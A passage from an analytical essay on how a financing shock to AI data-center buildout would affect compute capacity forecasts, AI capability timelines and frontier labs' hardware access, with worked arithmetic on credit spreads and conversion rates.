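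The same year would be a disaster for a chipmaker, because its sales would have halved. A forecaster who treated the fall in sales as a fall in compute would be badly wrong.

A long slump would lower capacity more than a short one. If installations stayed at 10 GW a year, capacity would reach about 40 GW after three years and level off at 50 GW, when annual retirements of a fifth of the stock would equal installations. At 20 GW a year, capacity would pass 64 GW after three years and keep growing toward 100 GW.

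Retirements would probably fall in a slump too, because owners who can't borrow to replace old chips have good reason to keep running them. If owners retired only 3 GW in the bad year, the total would be 37 GW instead of 34 GW.

### A normal outcome and a stressed one

The next step is to estimate installations from the list of projects, once for a normal financial market and once for a stressed one. "Stressed" needs a definition that people can check later, such as a period of at least six months in which lenders won't finance a new site unless an investment-grade company has agreed to pay the rent.

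This example starts with 30 GW of working capacity, about what Europe 2031 estimated for the start of 2026, plus 20 GW under construction and 50 GW that companies have only announced. The forecast is for the end of 2028 and assumes, to keep the arithmetic short, that owners replace every chip they retire.

| Stage | Capacity, GW | Working by 2028 if normal | Working by 2028 if stressed |
|---|---|---|---|
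| Installed | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Under construction | 20 | 18 (90%) | 14 (70%) |
| Announced | 50 | 20 (40%) | 5 (10%) |
| Total | 100 | 68 | 49 |

The rate for announced projects falls the most because a company can cancel them at little cost. Lenders to a half-built site have more reason to fund the rest, since an unfinished building earns nothing.

Supplier guarantees may not rescue many of the early projects. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026), Colette Kress said in November that Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio campus applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computers are under way. A project that can't find other financing would therefore not qualify.

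With a 25% chance of stress, the average of the two outcomes is:

0.75 × 68 + 0.25 × 49 = 63.25 GW

Financing risk therefore takes 4.75 GW off the normal forecast. Ordinary failures and delays take off 32 GW, almost seven times as much, reducing the 100 GW on the list to 68 GW. A forecaster who has time to improve only one part of the model should improve the normal conversion rates.

The average, 63.25 GW, is also an unlikely result, because capacity in this model ends up near either 68 GW or 49 GW. Publishing only the average leaves out the most useful part of the forecast. Someone deciding whether to build a power plant, for instance, would want to see both outcomes.

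Stress could also hit some borrowers and spare others. If neoclouds in a stressed market owned half of the unfinished capacity and hyperscalers in a normal market owned the rest, the total would be 58.5 GW. Credit markets in November 2026 looked more like this mixed case than like either extreme. The Federal Reserve found that spreads on corporate bonds (the extra interest companies pay compared with the government) were still below their long-run median, although they had risen slightly for weaker borrowers. CoreWeave's bonds were already in distress.

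### Projects that share a lender

The average doesn't depend on whether projects fail one at a time or all together. The range of likely results does.

We can treat the 50 GW of announced capacity as fifty projects of 1 GW each. Each has a 40% chance of working by 2028 in a normal market and a 10% chance in a stressed one. If the chance of a stressed market is 25%, each project's overall chance is 32.5%, and the expected working capacity in 2028 is 16.25 GW.

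If the projects succeed or fail independently, good luck at some sites mostly cancels bad luck at others. The standard deviation, a measure of how far results typically fall from the average, is:

√(50 × 0.325 × 0.675) ≈ 3.3 GW

If all fifty face the same financial market, two kinds of variation add up. There is still luck at single sites, which contributes a variance of about 10.1. There is also the difference between the two markets, which average 20 GW and 5 GW. That difference contributes much more:

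0.75 × 0.25 × (20 − 5)² ≈ 42.2

The total variance is about 52.3, so the standard deviation is about 7.2 GW. The chance of getting 10 GW or less rises from about 4% to about 25%, even though no single project has become riskier.

Splitting the buildout into more projects barely reduces the uncertainty if they all raise money in the same market. If developers split the same 50 GW into 500 projects of 100 MW, the standard deviation would fall to about 1 GW for independent projects but only to 6.6 GW for projects in the same market. Funding some projects from separate sources reduces the uncertainty much more. If half of the original fifty projects shared a market and the rest were independent, the standard deviation would be about 4.6 GW.

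Plenty of evidence indicates that AI projects share their backers. now Finance's *聯儲局調查* (2026) reports that the Fed wants close monitoring of the links between data center builders, public credit markets, private lenders and special-purpose financing companies. Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that the fall in CoreWeave's bonds raised questions about how private lenders were pricing AI loans in general. Parekh's *AI: Nvidia's $170 Billion Neocloud Safety Net* (2026) reports that shares in CoreWeave and two other neoclouds, Nebius and IREN, fell 15% to 20% in the same October week.

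Nvidia is another common backer. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* adds up its promises and investments, and Parekh relays the breakdown as $164.5 billion of guarantees and commitments plus more than $7 billion of shares. The headline overstates the amount for neoclouds, because the total includes the guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio campus. Without that guarantee, the total is about $67 billion.

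Support from a company as strong as Nvidia makes each project less likely to fail. now Finance reports that the Fed made a similar point about circular financing in general, saying that large companies could absorb losses and so protect the wider financial system. But if Nvidia changed its policy, it would affect every project that depended on it at the same time. A forecaster could reasonably give these projects a higher conversion rate in both markets while treating them as a single group.

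Shared lenders can also lower the average if one failure causes others. If a neocloud defaults and its lenders sell its chips at low prices, the chips securing other companies' loans lose value, and lenders may refuse to finance sites that would otherwise have gone ahead. The fifty-project example leaves this out because it fixes each project's chance in advance. To include it, a forecaster would have to lower the stressed rate for announced projects below 10% or raise the chance of stress.

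### How likely is a financing shock?

#### Past booms

The telecom bust is the obvious precedent, but one case can't support much confidence that AI finance will collapse too. Suppose a forecaster starts with no idea how often investment booms end in a financing shock and considers every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. After one boom that ended badly, the best estimate is two-thirds, with a 95% range of 16% to 99%. Adding Britain's railway crash of the 1840s raises the estimate to three-quarters, but the range is still 29% to 99%.

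Even that overstates the evidence, because people remember both booms partly for how they ended. A fair sample would have to include industries that borrowed heavily and grew quickly without a notable crash. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout*, compare AI with railroads, electricity, radio, cars, personal computers and several other technologies, and call such analogies "useful but dangerous". They also cite research showing that a sharp rise in an industry's share prices makes a crash more likely but doesn't necessarily mean lower average returns. That supports a higher chance of stress and a wider forecast range, but it is weak support for assuming that a crash is the normal ending.

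A forecaster also has to convert the chance that a boom will end badly at some point into a chance for the years the forecast covers. If there is a two-thirds chance of a shock within six years, and the risk is the same each year, the chance in the first two years is about 31%. Using the full two-thirds for the end of 2028 would cut the average to about 55 GW instead of the correct 62 GW.

#### Credit spreads

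Bond investors give a more current estimate. A credit default swap (CDS) is insurance against a borrower's default, and its yearly price is called the spread. At 1,200 basis points, or 12%, it costs $1.2 million a year to insure $10 million of debt. A rough formula turns the spread into a probability:

yearly chance of default ≈ spread ÷ (1 − share of the debt that lenders recover)

The table assumes that lenders recover 40% after a default and that the risk stays the same each year. CoreWeave's spread comes from *CoreWeave (NASDAQ: CRWV) Credit Default Swaps Signal 68% Default Risk* (Prior, 2026), Oracle's from *AI信贷担忧升温，CoreWeave股价跌近12%* (金融界, 2026), and Nvidia's from *Nvidia's $750bn AI deals push its credit default swaps to record* (Stan, 2026).

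| Borrower | Date in 2026 | Spread, basis points | Chance of default in two years | In five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | November 25 | 1,314 | 35% | 67% |
| Oracle | November 24 | 356 | 11% | 26% |
| Nvidia | July | 82 | 3% | 7% |

These chances of default are probably too high. Sellers of default insurance want a profit for taking the risk, so they charge more than the losses they expect. Heavy demand can push the price up further. *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes* (DiMauro, 2026) reported in October that investors were buying up protection against defaults by CoreWeave and Oracle. The estimates also depend on the assumed recovery. If lenders expected to get back only 20%, the same CoreWeave spread would imply a five-year chance of default of 56%.

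A default by CoreWeave is also a different event from a shock to the whole market. Suppose CoreWeave would have an 80% chance of defaulting within two years in a stressed market and a 20% chance in a normal one. A 35% chance overall would then imply a 26% chance of stress. If CoreWeave were a weaker company, with a 30% chance of defaulting in a normal market and the same 80% chance in a stressed one, the same spread would imply only an 11% chance of stress. Oracle's spread is a useful check because Oracle has large earnings from other businesses, so lenders have fewer reasons to doubt it apart from doubts about AI in general.

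CoreWeave's managers say its $104 billion of signed future business can cover its debt commitments, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Shares Fall 25% While Credit Swaps Top 1,000 Basis Points* (2026). The signed business is about twice the $51 billion of debt and obligations that Owen (2026) attributes to the company in *What CoreWeave's CDS spike means for AI debt*. But EconoTimes adds that part of this business depends on CoreWeave having capacity available. CoreWeave may have to borrow more to build that capacity before customers pay for it, so the contracts give lenders less assurance than the same amount of cash would.

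#### Forecasting questions

On October 10, 2026, traders on the prediction market Polymarket gave a 6% chance that the AI bubble would burst by the end of the year, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026). The article treated this as a long shot, but 6% isn't especially low for a period of less than 12 weeks. At the same rate, the chance of the bubble bursting within two years would be about 42%.

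The wording of the question is a bigger problem for a compute forecaster. Nvidia's shares fell 47.5% between October 6 and November 20 (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*). Many people would call that a burst bubble, even though Nvidia raised its 2027 revenue forecast in the same week. It would be better to forecast whether the world will add less AI capacity in 2028 than in 2027, or whether any neocloud with more than 1 GW will miss a debt payment by a given date.

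Together these sources suggest perhaps a 15% to 35% chance of market-wide stress by the end of 2028, and a higher chance for neoclouds alone. This range is a judgement, since the methods measure different things and all have known biases. The average isn't very sensitive to this probability, falling from 65.2 GW at 15% to 61.4 GW at 35%. Changing the normal conversion rate for announced projects from 40% to 30% would lower the average by about as much.

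### The objection that markets already price the risk

Investors know about supplier financing, and share and bond prices already reflect their worries. A forecaster who applies a further discount may seem to claim to know better than people with money at stake.

A forecast built from a list of announced data centers leaves out financing risk, however well investors have priced it, because the list doesn't get shorter when CoreWeave's bonds fall. The argument that the market has already priced the risk would be a good one to make to someone buying those bonds, but a forecaster who fully accepts the market's estimate still has to add it to the model. The calculation with credit spreads does this.

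The objection is right about some starting figures. An analyst's revenue forecast for Nvidia may already be an average of good and bad outcomes. If so, converting that revenue into chips and then subtracting another 7% for financing risk counts the risk twice. Whether the discount is appropriate depends on whether the source's figure assumes that plans go well, like the 68 GW, or is an average, like the 63.25 GW.

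Prices can also be wrong for a long time. Wang and Chen review research on why pessimists often can't correct them. Betting against an overvalued company is costly and risky, and skilled traders sometimes prefer to profit from a bubble while it lasts. CoreWeave's spread rose from a mid-October peak of about 1,140 basis points to 1,314 in late November, and its business can hardly have changed that much in six weeks. A forecaster who followed every movement would keep revising the 2028 forecast because of news that had little to do with construction. An average over several months is safer, unless a clear event, such as a missed payment, has occurred.

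### Delays counted twice

A second objection is that supplier-backed projects are often the ones that lack power, permits or equipment. Reducing a forecast for physical delay and again for weak financing could therefore penalize the same project twice.

This is a real danger for anyone who multiplies two separate discounts. Suppose physical problems will stop 60% of the 50 GW of announced capacity, and financing problems will stop 30%. The result depends on how far the two groups overlap:

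- If every project that loses its financing was already stuck for physical reasons, 20 GW will be built.
- If the two problems are unrelated, 14 GW will be built.
- If no project has both problems, only 5 GW will be built.

The two-state model avoids this by using one rate for each market. The normal-market rate of 40% already includes physical delay. The stressed-market rate of 10% is the share of projects that would overcome both physical and financial obstacles, so it needs no further discount. A forecaster can estimate the stressed-market rate by starting with the projects that would be working in a normal market and judging which would lose their funding in a stressed one. OpenAI's site in New Mexico, for example, is waiting for a gas pipeline. If the pipeline won't arrive before 2029, weak financing can't further reduce the site's contribution to 2028.

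Physical limits can also make financing matter less. In the worked example, developers install 38 GW in a normal market. If chip factories could supply only enough for 30 GW, the normal outcome would fall to 60 GW. The stressed outcome would stay at 49 GW because developers would need chips for only 19 GW. The average would be 57.25 GW, and financing risk would lower the forecast by 2.75 GW instead of 4.75 GW.

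Physical delays can also cause financing problems. A developer who has to wait an extra year for electricity may need to refinance at a bad time, so a delay in 2027 can lead to bankruptcy in 2028. Projects with long waits and short loans should therefore get a lower completion rate in the stressed market than other projects at the same stage.

### Warning signs and what to do about them

A warning sign should multiply the odds of a shock by how many times more often it appears before shocks than in normal periods. Suppose the chance of a shock is 25%, and a sign appears before 60% of shocks but in only 20% of normal periods. The sign is three times as common before shocks, so the odds rise from 1:3 to 3:3, which is a 50% chance. In the worked example, this lowers the average from 63.25 to 58.5 GW.

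A forecaster should count signs with the same cause only once. 金融界 reports that on November 24, 2026, CoreWeave's shares fell by almost 12%, the yield on one of its bonds passed 17% and its CDS spread rose by 8.5%. A forecaster who treated the share price and the bond yield as two independent signs of this strength would raise the estimated chance of stress to 75% because of one piece of news about one company.

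| Sign | How to change the forecast |
|---|---|
| One neocloud's spread passes 1,000 basis points | Lower the rates for that company's unfinished sites and leave the hyperscalers' alone |
| Spreads also rise sharply at Oracle and the hyperscalers | Raise the chance of stress for every project, for example from 25% to 40%, which takes off about 3 GW |
| Neoclouds replace long loans with short ones | Lower the stressed rate for sites that must refinance before they open |
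| A supplier gives more support as other lenders leave | Keep next year's installations, but raise the chance of stress in later years and treat the supported projects as one group |
| A supplier tightens its conditions or makes its first payment on a guarantee | Cut the rate for announced projects that rely on that supplier |
| Builders stop work at a site that has power and permits | Cut the rate for sites under construction, whatever bond prices are doing |
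| A richer tenant takes over a stalled site | Put the site back in the total and change the user |
| A lab raises a large sum from outside investors | Raise the rates for sites that the lab has agreed to rent |

By late November 2026 the first sign had clearly appeared. Owen reports that an S&P Global analyst told CNBC that a spread of 1,000 basis points or more generally signals distress. The second sign was beginning to appear. On November 24, Oracle's spread rose by 7%, Nvidia's by 3.4%, and Meta's and Amazon's by a little over 2%. These are percentages of the spread itself, so for a company with a spread of 80 basis points, a 3.4% rise is less than 3 basis points. It would take many such days to justify raising the chance of stress to 40%.

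There was some evidence of the third sign too. Nebius took a 364-day loan from Citi while the market for riskier bonds waited for the US midterm elections, according to Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026). A company may take a short loan simply because it expects better terms after an election. The loan becomes a warning if the company can't later replace it with a longer one. A borrower with a 364-day loan may have to refinance before its new site earns any money.

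Statements from suppliers are much weaker evidence. On October 15, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that CoreWeave's cost of capital was falling and that CoreWeave needed no backstop. That same day, credit default swaps on CoreWeave's debt implied a 60% chance of default, according to *Nvidia's Huang says CoreWeave needs no backstop* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia owns part of CoreWeave and sells it chips, so Huang had reasons to sound confident regardless of CoreWeave's condition.

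The most reassuring sign in November was Anthropic's public share sale, which Bomey calls the largest ever. The shares lost most of their early gains within two days but still closed above the $83 offering price. Outside investors were therefore still willing to fund a frontier lab during a sell-off, which should raise the expected completion rate for sites that Anthropic has agreed to rent. It should raise the rate much less for sites run by a neocloud whose main tenant is another lab.

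Rising chip sales can hide financing stress, because customers pay for this year's chips largely with money they have already raised. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Shares Lose 26% Through Nov. 28 as Market Reassesses Valuation* (2026) reports that Nvidia's shares lost 26% in November even though its revenue had doubled in a year. Telecom carriers kept spending after their funding dried up in 2000, so forecasters who waited for sales to fall before raising their estimate of the risk would have been at least six months late.

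## What a financing shock would do to scaling timelines

If lenders and suppliers pulled back, AI labs would probably still get more compute each year than the year before, but less than they had planned. The delay to any new capability would depend on how fast compute normally grows, and even more on whether better algorithms can make up for the missing chips.

### Turning a shortfall into a delay

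Suppose compute normally grows by a factor of g each year. A shock cuts that to h for d years, and then growth returns to g. By the end of the slump compute has grown by h^d instead of g^d, so it is too small by a factor of (g ÷ h)^d. The delay is the time it takes to make up that factor at the normal rate:

delay = d × ln(g ÷ h) ÷ ln g = d × (1 − ln h ÷ ln g)

Suppose total compute normally grows 2.5-fold a year, the recent rate for new chips. If a shock cuts growth to 1.25-fold for two years, compute rises by 56% when it would otherwise have risen more than sixfold. Labs end up with a quarter of what they expected, and the delay is:

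2 × (1 − ln 1.25 ÷ ln 2.5) ≈ 1.5 years

If growth stopped completely, the delay would equal the length of the slump, two years. It would be longer only if compute shrank.

Better algorithms shorten the delay, because capabilities depend on effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year regardless of the shock, effective compute normally grows 15-fold a year and still grows 7.5-fold a year in the slump:

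2 × (1 − ln 7.5 ÷ ln 15) ≈ 0.5 years

Labs are still missing three-quarters of the chips they expected, but at 15-fold a year they make up the difference in six months.

The formula leaves out any rebound. If growth came back at 3.5-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, compute would return to its old path after about four years, and later milestones would arrive on time. The full delay also applies only to milestones far enough away. In the first example, anything labs would normally have reached six months or more after the shock began slips by the full year and a half, while a milestone that was one month away when the shock began slips by only about three months.

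A single lab's compute can grow faster than the world's. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If their compute grows in line with their spending, and a shock halves both annual growth factors for two years, each lab ends up with a quarter of the compute it would otherwise have had. That sets Anthropic back one year and OpenAI about 1.3 years, because a lab that normally grows faster makes up the same proportional shortfall sooner.

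### Whether better algorithms need more compute

The half-year estimate is right only if algorithms keep improving at the old pace while labs have far fewer chips to test ideas on. The sixfold rate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who put many benchmarks on one scale and used it to estimate how much less compute newer models need for the same capability. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, got about 3.5-fold by another method, with a 95% range from roughly 2-fold to 37-fold. Across that range, the delay in the example would be between 0.3 and 0.9 years, so the exact rate matters less than whether algorithms would keep improving at that rate in a slump.

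Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Both can be true, because the final training run uses only a small part of a lab's compute. Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That total includes reinforcement learning, the training stage after learning from text, according to a forum post in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Another user replied that the largest models could still have used more, since McCandlish's claim covers only "most"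 models.

An Nvidia H100 can sustain about 400 trillion operations a second in training, so a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs about $140 million, or 1.4% of what Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in a quarter. A financing shock is therefore unlikely to stop a lab from training a model of today's usual size, but it would have more effect on the experiments that lead to the next model.

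How much those experiments matter is part of a dispute about Anthropic's recent progress. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, AP (2026) reported. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the true share is less than half, because a lab whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips as well. One model that Tadepalli uses is:

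software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

By this formula, a lab that kept its usual staff but got a quarter of the research compute it expected would progress at 54% of the expected pace. It would need about three times as much labor to make up the loss.

Some algorithms also work better at larger scale, so part of the measured gain in efficiency may depend on growing training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A lab trains a 2026 model with 3 × 10^25 operations, and matching its performance with 2025 algorithms would take 10^26, so the gain is about 3.3-fold. If the lab had trained it with the same compute as its 2025 model, the gain would have been 2.5-fold. Davidson guesses that companies compare models every few months, when compute has grown less,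 so their estimates include little of this effect.

Small experiments do show slower gains. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using each year's public methods and data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient, for a combined gain of about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Larger scale may explain part of the gap between that and sixfold a year, but so may the labs' private methods and improvements in reinforcement learning, which the experiment left out.

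### A forecast for slower compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues forecast METR's time horizon under the assumption that algorithmic progress depends entirely on research compute. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI agent completes with a given reliability. At 50% reliability, it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on effective training compute, and algorithms improve through experiments that use compute. As algorithms get better, further improvements may become harder to find, so a fixed number of chips would produce slower and slower progress. In the long run:

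growth rate of algorithms = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of experimental compute

Here λ measures how much more progress comes from extra compute, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and growth rates are logarithmic. If training and experimental compute grow together, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to theirs. If compute growth fell from 2.5-fold to 1.25-fold, the logarithmic rate would fall by 76%, so a time horizon doubling that took seven months would take about 29.

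Compute growth and algorithmic progress now slow by the same proportion, so the delay from the two-year slump goes back to 1.5 years, however fast algorithms were improving before.

Whitfill and colleagues also tried adding researchers to the model. They used an estimate that labor accounts for two-thirds of the input to algorithmic research, and assumed that OpenAI's staff would keep growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth rate of compute then cut the time horizon's growth rate by about 45% instead of 50%. With the same values, the delay in the two-year example is 1.2 years.

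| Assumption about algorithms | Delay from the two-year slump |
|---|---|
| They don't improve | 1.5 years |
| They improve sixfold a year regardless of compute | 0.5 years |
| They improve in proportion to growth in research compute | 1.5 years |
| They depend on research compute and a growing staff | 1.2 years |

The last two rows give long-run delays. Missed experiments slow algorithmic progress only after a lag, so milestones soon after the start of a slump would slip by less than these rows show.

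Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of open models. Models within each family use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. A single slope relating compute to time horizon explained 91% of the variation within the groups they compared, and 95% after they adjusted for how efficiently the developers had used their compute. That supports the link between training compute and capability, but it doesn't test whether better algorithms need more research compute. OpenAI's history doesn't settle that either, because its compute and its models' time horizons both grew steadily, as they would have if algorithms had improved at a steady rate on their own.

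The forecast uses OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI would then handle month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. These delays are much longer than the 1.5 years for a temporary shock because the slowdown in the forecast never ends, so each later milestone is delayed more. After a temporary shock, the delay stops growing, so the seven-year figure would overstate the effect of a two-year credit crunch.

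The projected slowdown hasn't started, so it is too early to check the forecast. But time horizons have grown faster since the paper came out. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* lowered its estimate of the doubling time to between 4 and 4.5 months. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, put growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and projected that it would slow once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending.

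Time horizons grew faster after 2023 even though growth in the computing power of new chips slowed, which is evidence against a strictly proportional relationship between the two. Labs' own research compute may have grown faster than the world total, and labs also found a better use for it in reinforcement learning. A lab can therefore make faster progress for a while without faster growth in total compute, which suggests that it could also offset part of a compute shortage.

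*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time-horizon measure, predicted that limits on compute would slow the trend somewhat and that more investment in algorithms would partly compensate. In a financing shock, though, a lab may not have the money for that investment. For the two-year example, the most defensible estimate is a delay of six to 18 months, and the evidence about experiments supports the upper half of that range while people still lead the research.

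### What published timelines assume about money

The shortest prominent timeline comes from the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the world's best human researchers without AI.

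Most of their methods extend recent trends, such as the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs. The simple extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Anthropic's compute spending grew very quickly while those trends formed, so extending them assumes that Anthropic will keep getting the chips it needs. None of the methods assigns a separate probability to a financing shock.

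The group's previous forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), explicitly set such limits aside by making its dates "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible". A lab that can't borrow money to buy available chips is going slower than that, so an unconditional date has to include financing risk. One of the forecast's methods did use AI companies' revenue, but as a sign of how capable AI has become.

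In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, expected slower growth in training compute and staff to slow progress, leaving aside AI's own contribution to research. They later moved to shorter timelines, mainly because of evidence that this contribution is already large.

That evidence is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a November 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests that the speed-up may instead be a one-time boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, the method used to train reasoning models. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast when it introduced reasoning models in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If both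 labs got the same boost, Anthropic's speed-up is weaker evidence that AI can soon replace research staff or make up for a shortage of chips.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects full automation much later, with a median of 2040. He told Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, that the main disagreement was over a software-only singularity. In this feedback loop, AI systems keep improving AI research on a fixed pool of compute. Erdil gives it a 10% to 20% chance of happening within three years, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks it more likely than not.

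A financing shock would probably cause a longer delay if Erdil is right than if Kokotajlo is, because research would keep needing more chips. But a delay of 1.5 years is only about a tenth of the wait until 2040. If Kokotajlo is right, labs may reach the 2027 milestone mostly with hardware they have already paid for. Because of lead times for chips and data centers, a shock in 2027 would mainly reduce the compute available in 2028 and later. Financing risk therefore matters most to people who expect AI to automate research around 2029 to 2032. By then a shortage of chips could have built up, and a year's delay would still be a large part of the wait.

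Averaged over outcomes with and without financing stress, the expected delay is small. If the chance of stress is 25%, as in the earlier worked example, a delay of 0.5 to 1.5 years pushes the expected date back by 1.5 to 4.5 months. Uncertainty about AI progress itself is far larger. In August, Lifland's 80% range for the arrival of an AI that could replace a lab's software engineers ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

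### Serving customers or doing research

A lab can move chips between research and serving customers, so its research could slow by much more or much less than its total compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives invented figures for a lab that slows down on purpose. Research on new capabilities falls from 66% of the lab's compute to 20%, while 51% goes to serving customers. With the same number of chips, the lab would then spend 70% less compute on this research.

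Moving chips into research instead would more than triple research compute. That equals about 1.3 years of growth at 2.5-fold a year, but a lab can make this move only once.

Whether a lab shifted chips toward research or toward serving customers would depend partly on what caused the shock. If customers stopped paying, the chips that had served them would be idle, and researchers could use them for as long as the lab could afford the rent. If lenders pulled out while customers kept paying, a lab short of money would have good reason to cut research first, because research chips would use up cash without bringing any in. Without new investment, OpenAI, whose losses exceed its revenue, would have to make large cuts somewhere.

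Labs could also rent chips cheaply from bankrupt owners, much as buyers of failed telecom companies' cables got cheap capacity after 2001. How much they gained would depend on their existing contracts. Suppose a lab has a $10 billion compute budget and has committed $7 billion of it to long contracts at the old price. If rental prices halve, the other $3 billion buys twice as much, and the lab gets 30% more compute. But if its budget also falls to $8 billion, it has only $1 billion to spend at the new price and gets 10% less compute than before.

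Cheap rentals would help most at the start of a slump, when plenty of recent chips were available. They couldn't replace the newer chips that factories hadn't made because nobody had ordered them.

Compute also affects what a finished model can do. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) describes models that keep improving when given more compute per task than they ever had in training. In a slump, a lab might still demonstrate a new ability by concentrating its chips on a few tasks, but have too few to offer it to many customers. The slump would then delay the first demonstration less than it would delay wide use.

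Forecasters could follow these choices if labs published them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular reporting of how labs allocate compute. In one week of July 2026, research led by AI took about 12% of Anthropic's research and development compute and safety work took about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). In a slump, forecasters would first check whether total research compute had fallen faster than compute serving customers. They could then compare safety research's share with the 6% figure to see whether it had held as the budget shrank.

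### Before and after AI can do the research

As long as people do most of the research, a lab that is short of chips still has its researchers. They can choose their experiments more carefully, run smaller ones and spend longer studying the results. This is why, in Tadepalli's formula, a lab with a quarter of the expected compute still progresses at 54% of the expected pace. A lab that also had to lay off researchers would progress more slowly.

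Once AI does the research, labor depends on compute too. A lab with a quarter of the expected compute could run only a quarter as many AI researchers and experiments. The exponents in the formula add up to one, so research would go at 25% of the expected pace. A shortage of the same size would therefore slow research more in the short term after automation than before it.

But AI researchers can also make better use of the chips they have. A more efficient algorithm lets the same hardware run more of them, and they may then find the next improvement sooner. Davidson describes a common test of whether this loop would speed up:

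r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

If r is above 1, each round of improvement more than makes up for the growing difficulty of finding the next, so progress accelerates on fixed hardware. If r is below 1, it slows until more chips arrive. Gains that appear only in larger training runs make r look higher than it would be in a slump, although Davidson thinks the error is small.

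With r well above 1, a financing shock after automation would hardly change the timeline. Erdil describes the possible result as something like ten years of progress in six months, so canceling an order for chips due a year later would make no difference. With r below 1, the lab would need those chips to keep making progress, and the shock could cause a longer delay than it would have a few years earlier.

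The same two-year slump could therefore delay a rapid takeoff by 6 to 18 months if labs ran short of chips well before automation, but hardly at all if the shortage began a year after automation.

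## How secure frontier labs' access to hardware is

In a financing shock, some labs would lose more compute than others. A lab that couldn't pay for the chips it rents might lose them to a richer customer, even if the world's total compute stayed the same.

A lab has access to hardware if it can run its own jobs on working chips, at a price it can afford, until a known date. It can own the chips, lease them, rent capacity from a cloud company, or reserve capacity that doesn't exist yet.

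### Owning, leasing, renting and reserving

| What the lab has | Who holds the chips | What can end its access |
|---|---|---|
| Its own chips | The lab | It misses loan payments and lenders seize the chips, or it loses the building or power |
| Leased chips | The lab, or a data center operator working for it | It misses rent, or the operator fails |
| A take-or-pay contract with a cloud company | The cloud company | It misses payments, the cloud company goes bankrupt or delivers late, or either side uses a right to cancel |
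| An option on future capacity | Nobody yet | The developer never finishes, or the supplier favors another customer |

A take-or-pay contract mainly protects the supplier. Anthropic has promised Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, even if it leaves some of the capacity unused. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports these figures from the November 2 version of Anthropic's S-1, the registration statement a US company files before selling shares to the public. Anthropic can end these contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them and doesn't fix the problem.

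Anthropic can also cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered, which would save it money but leave it without the compute. Microsoft told investors in October that some of the capacity it rents from other companies was running late. A lab that rents only from hyperscalers can therefore still depend on a neocloud it has no contract with.

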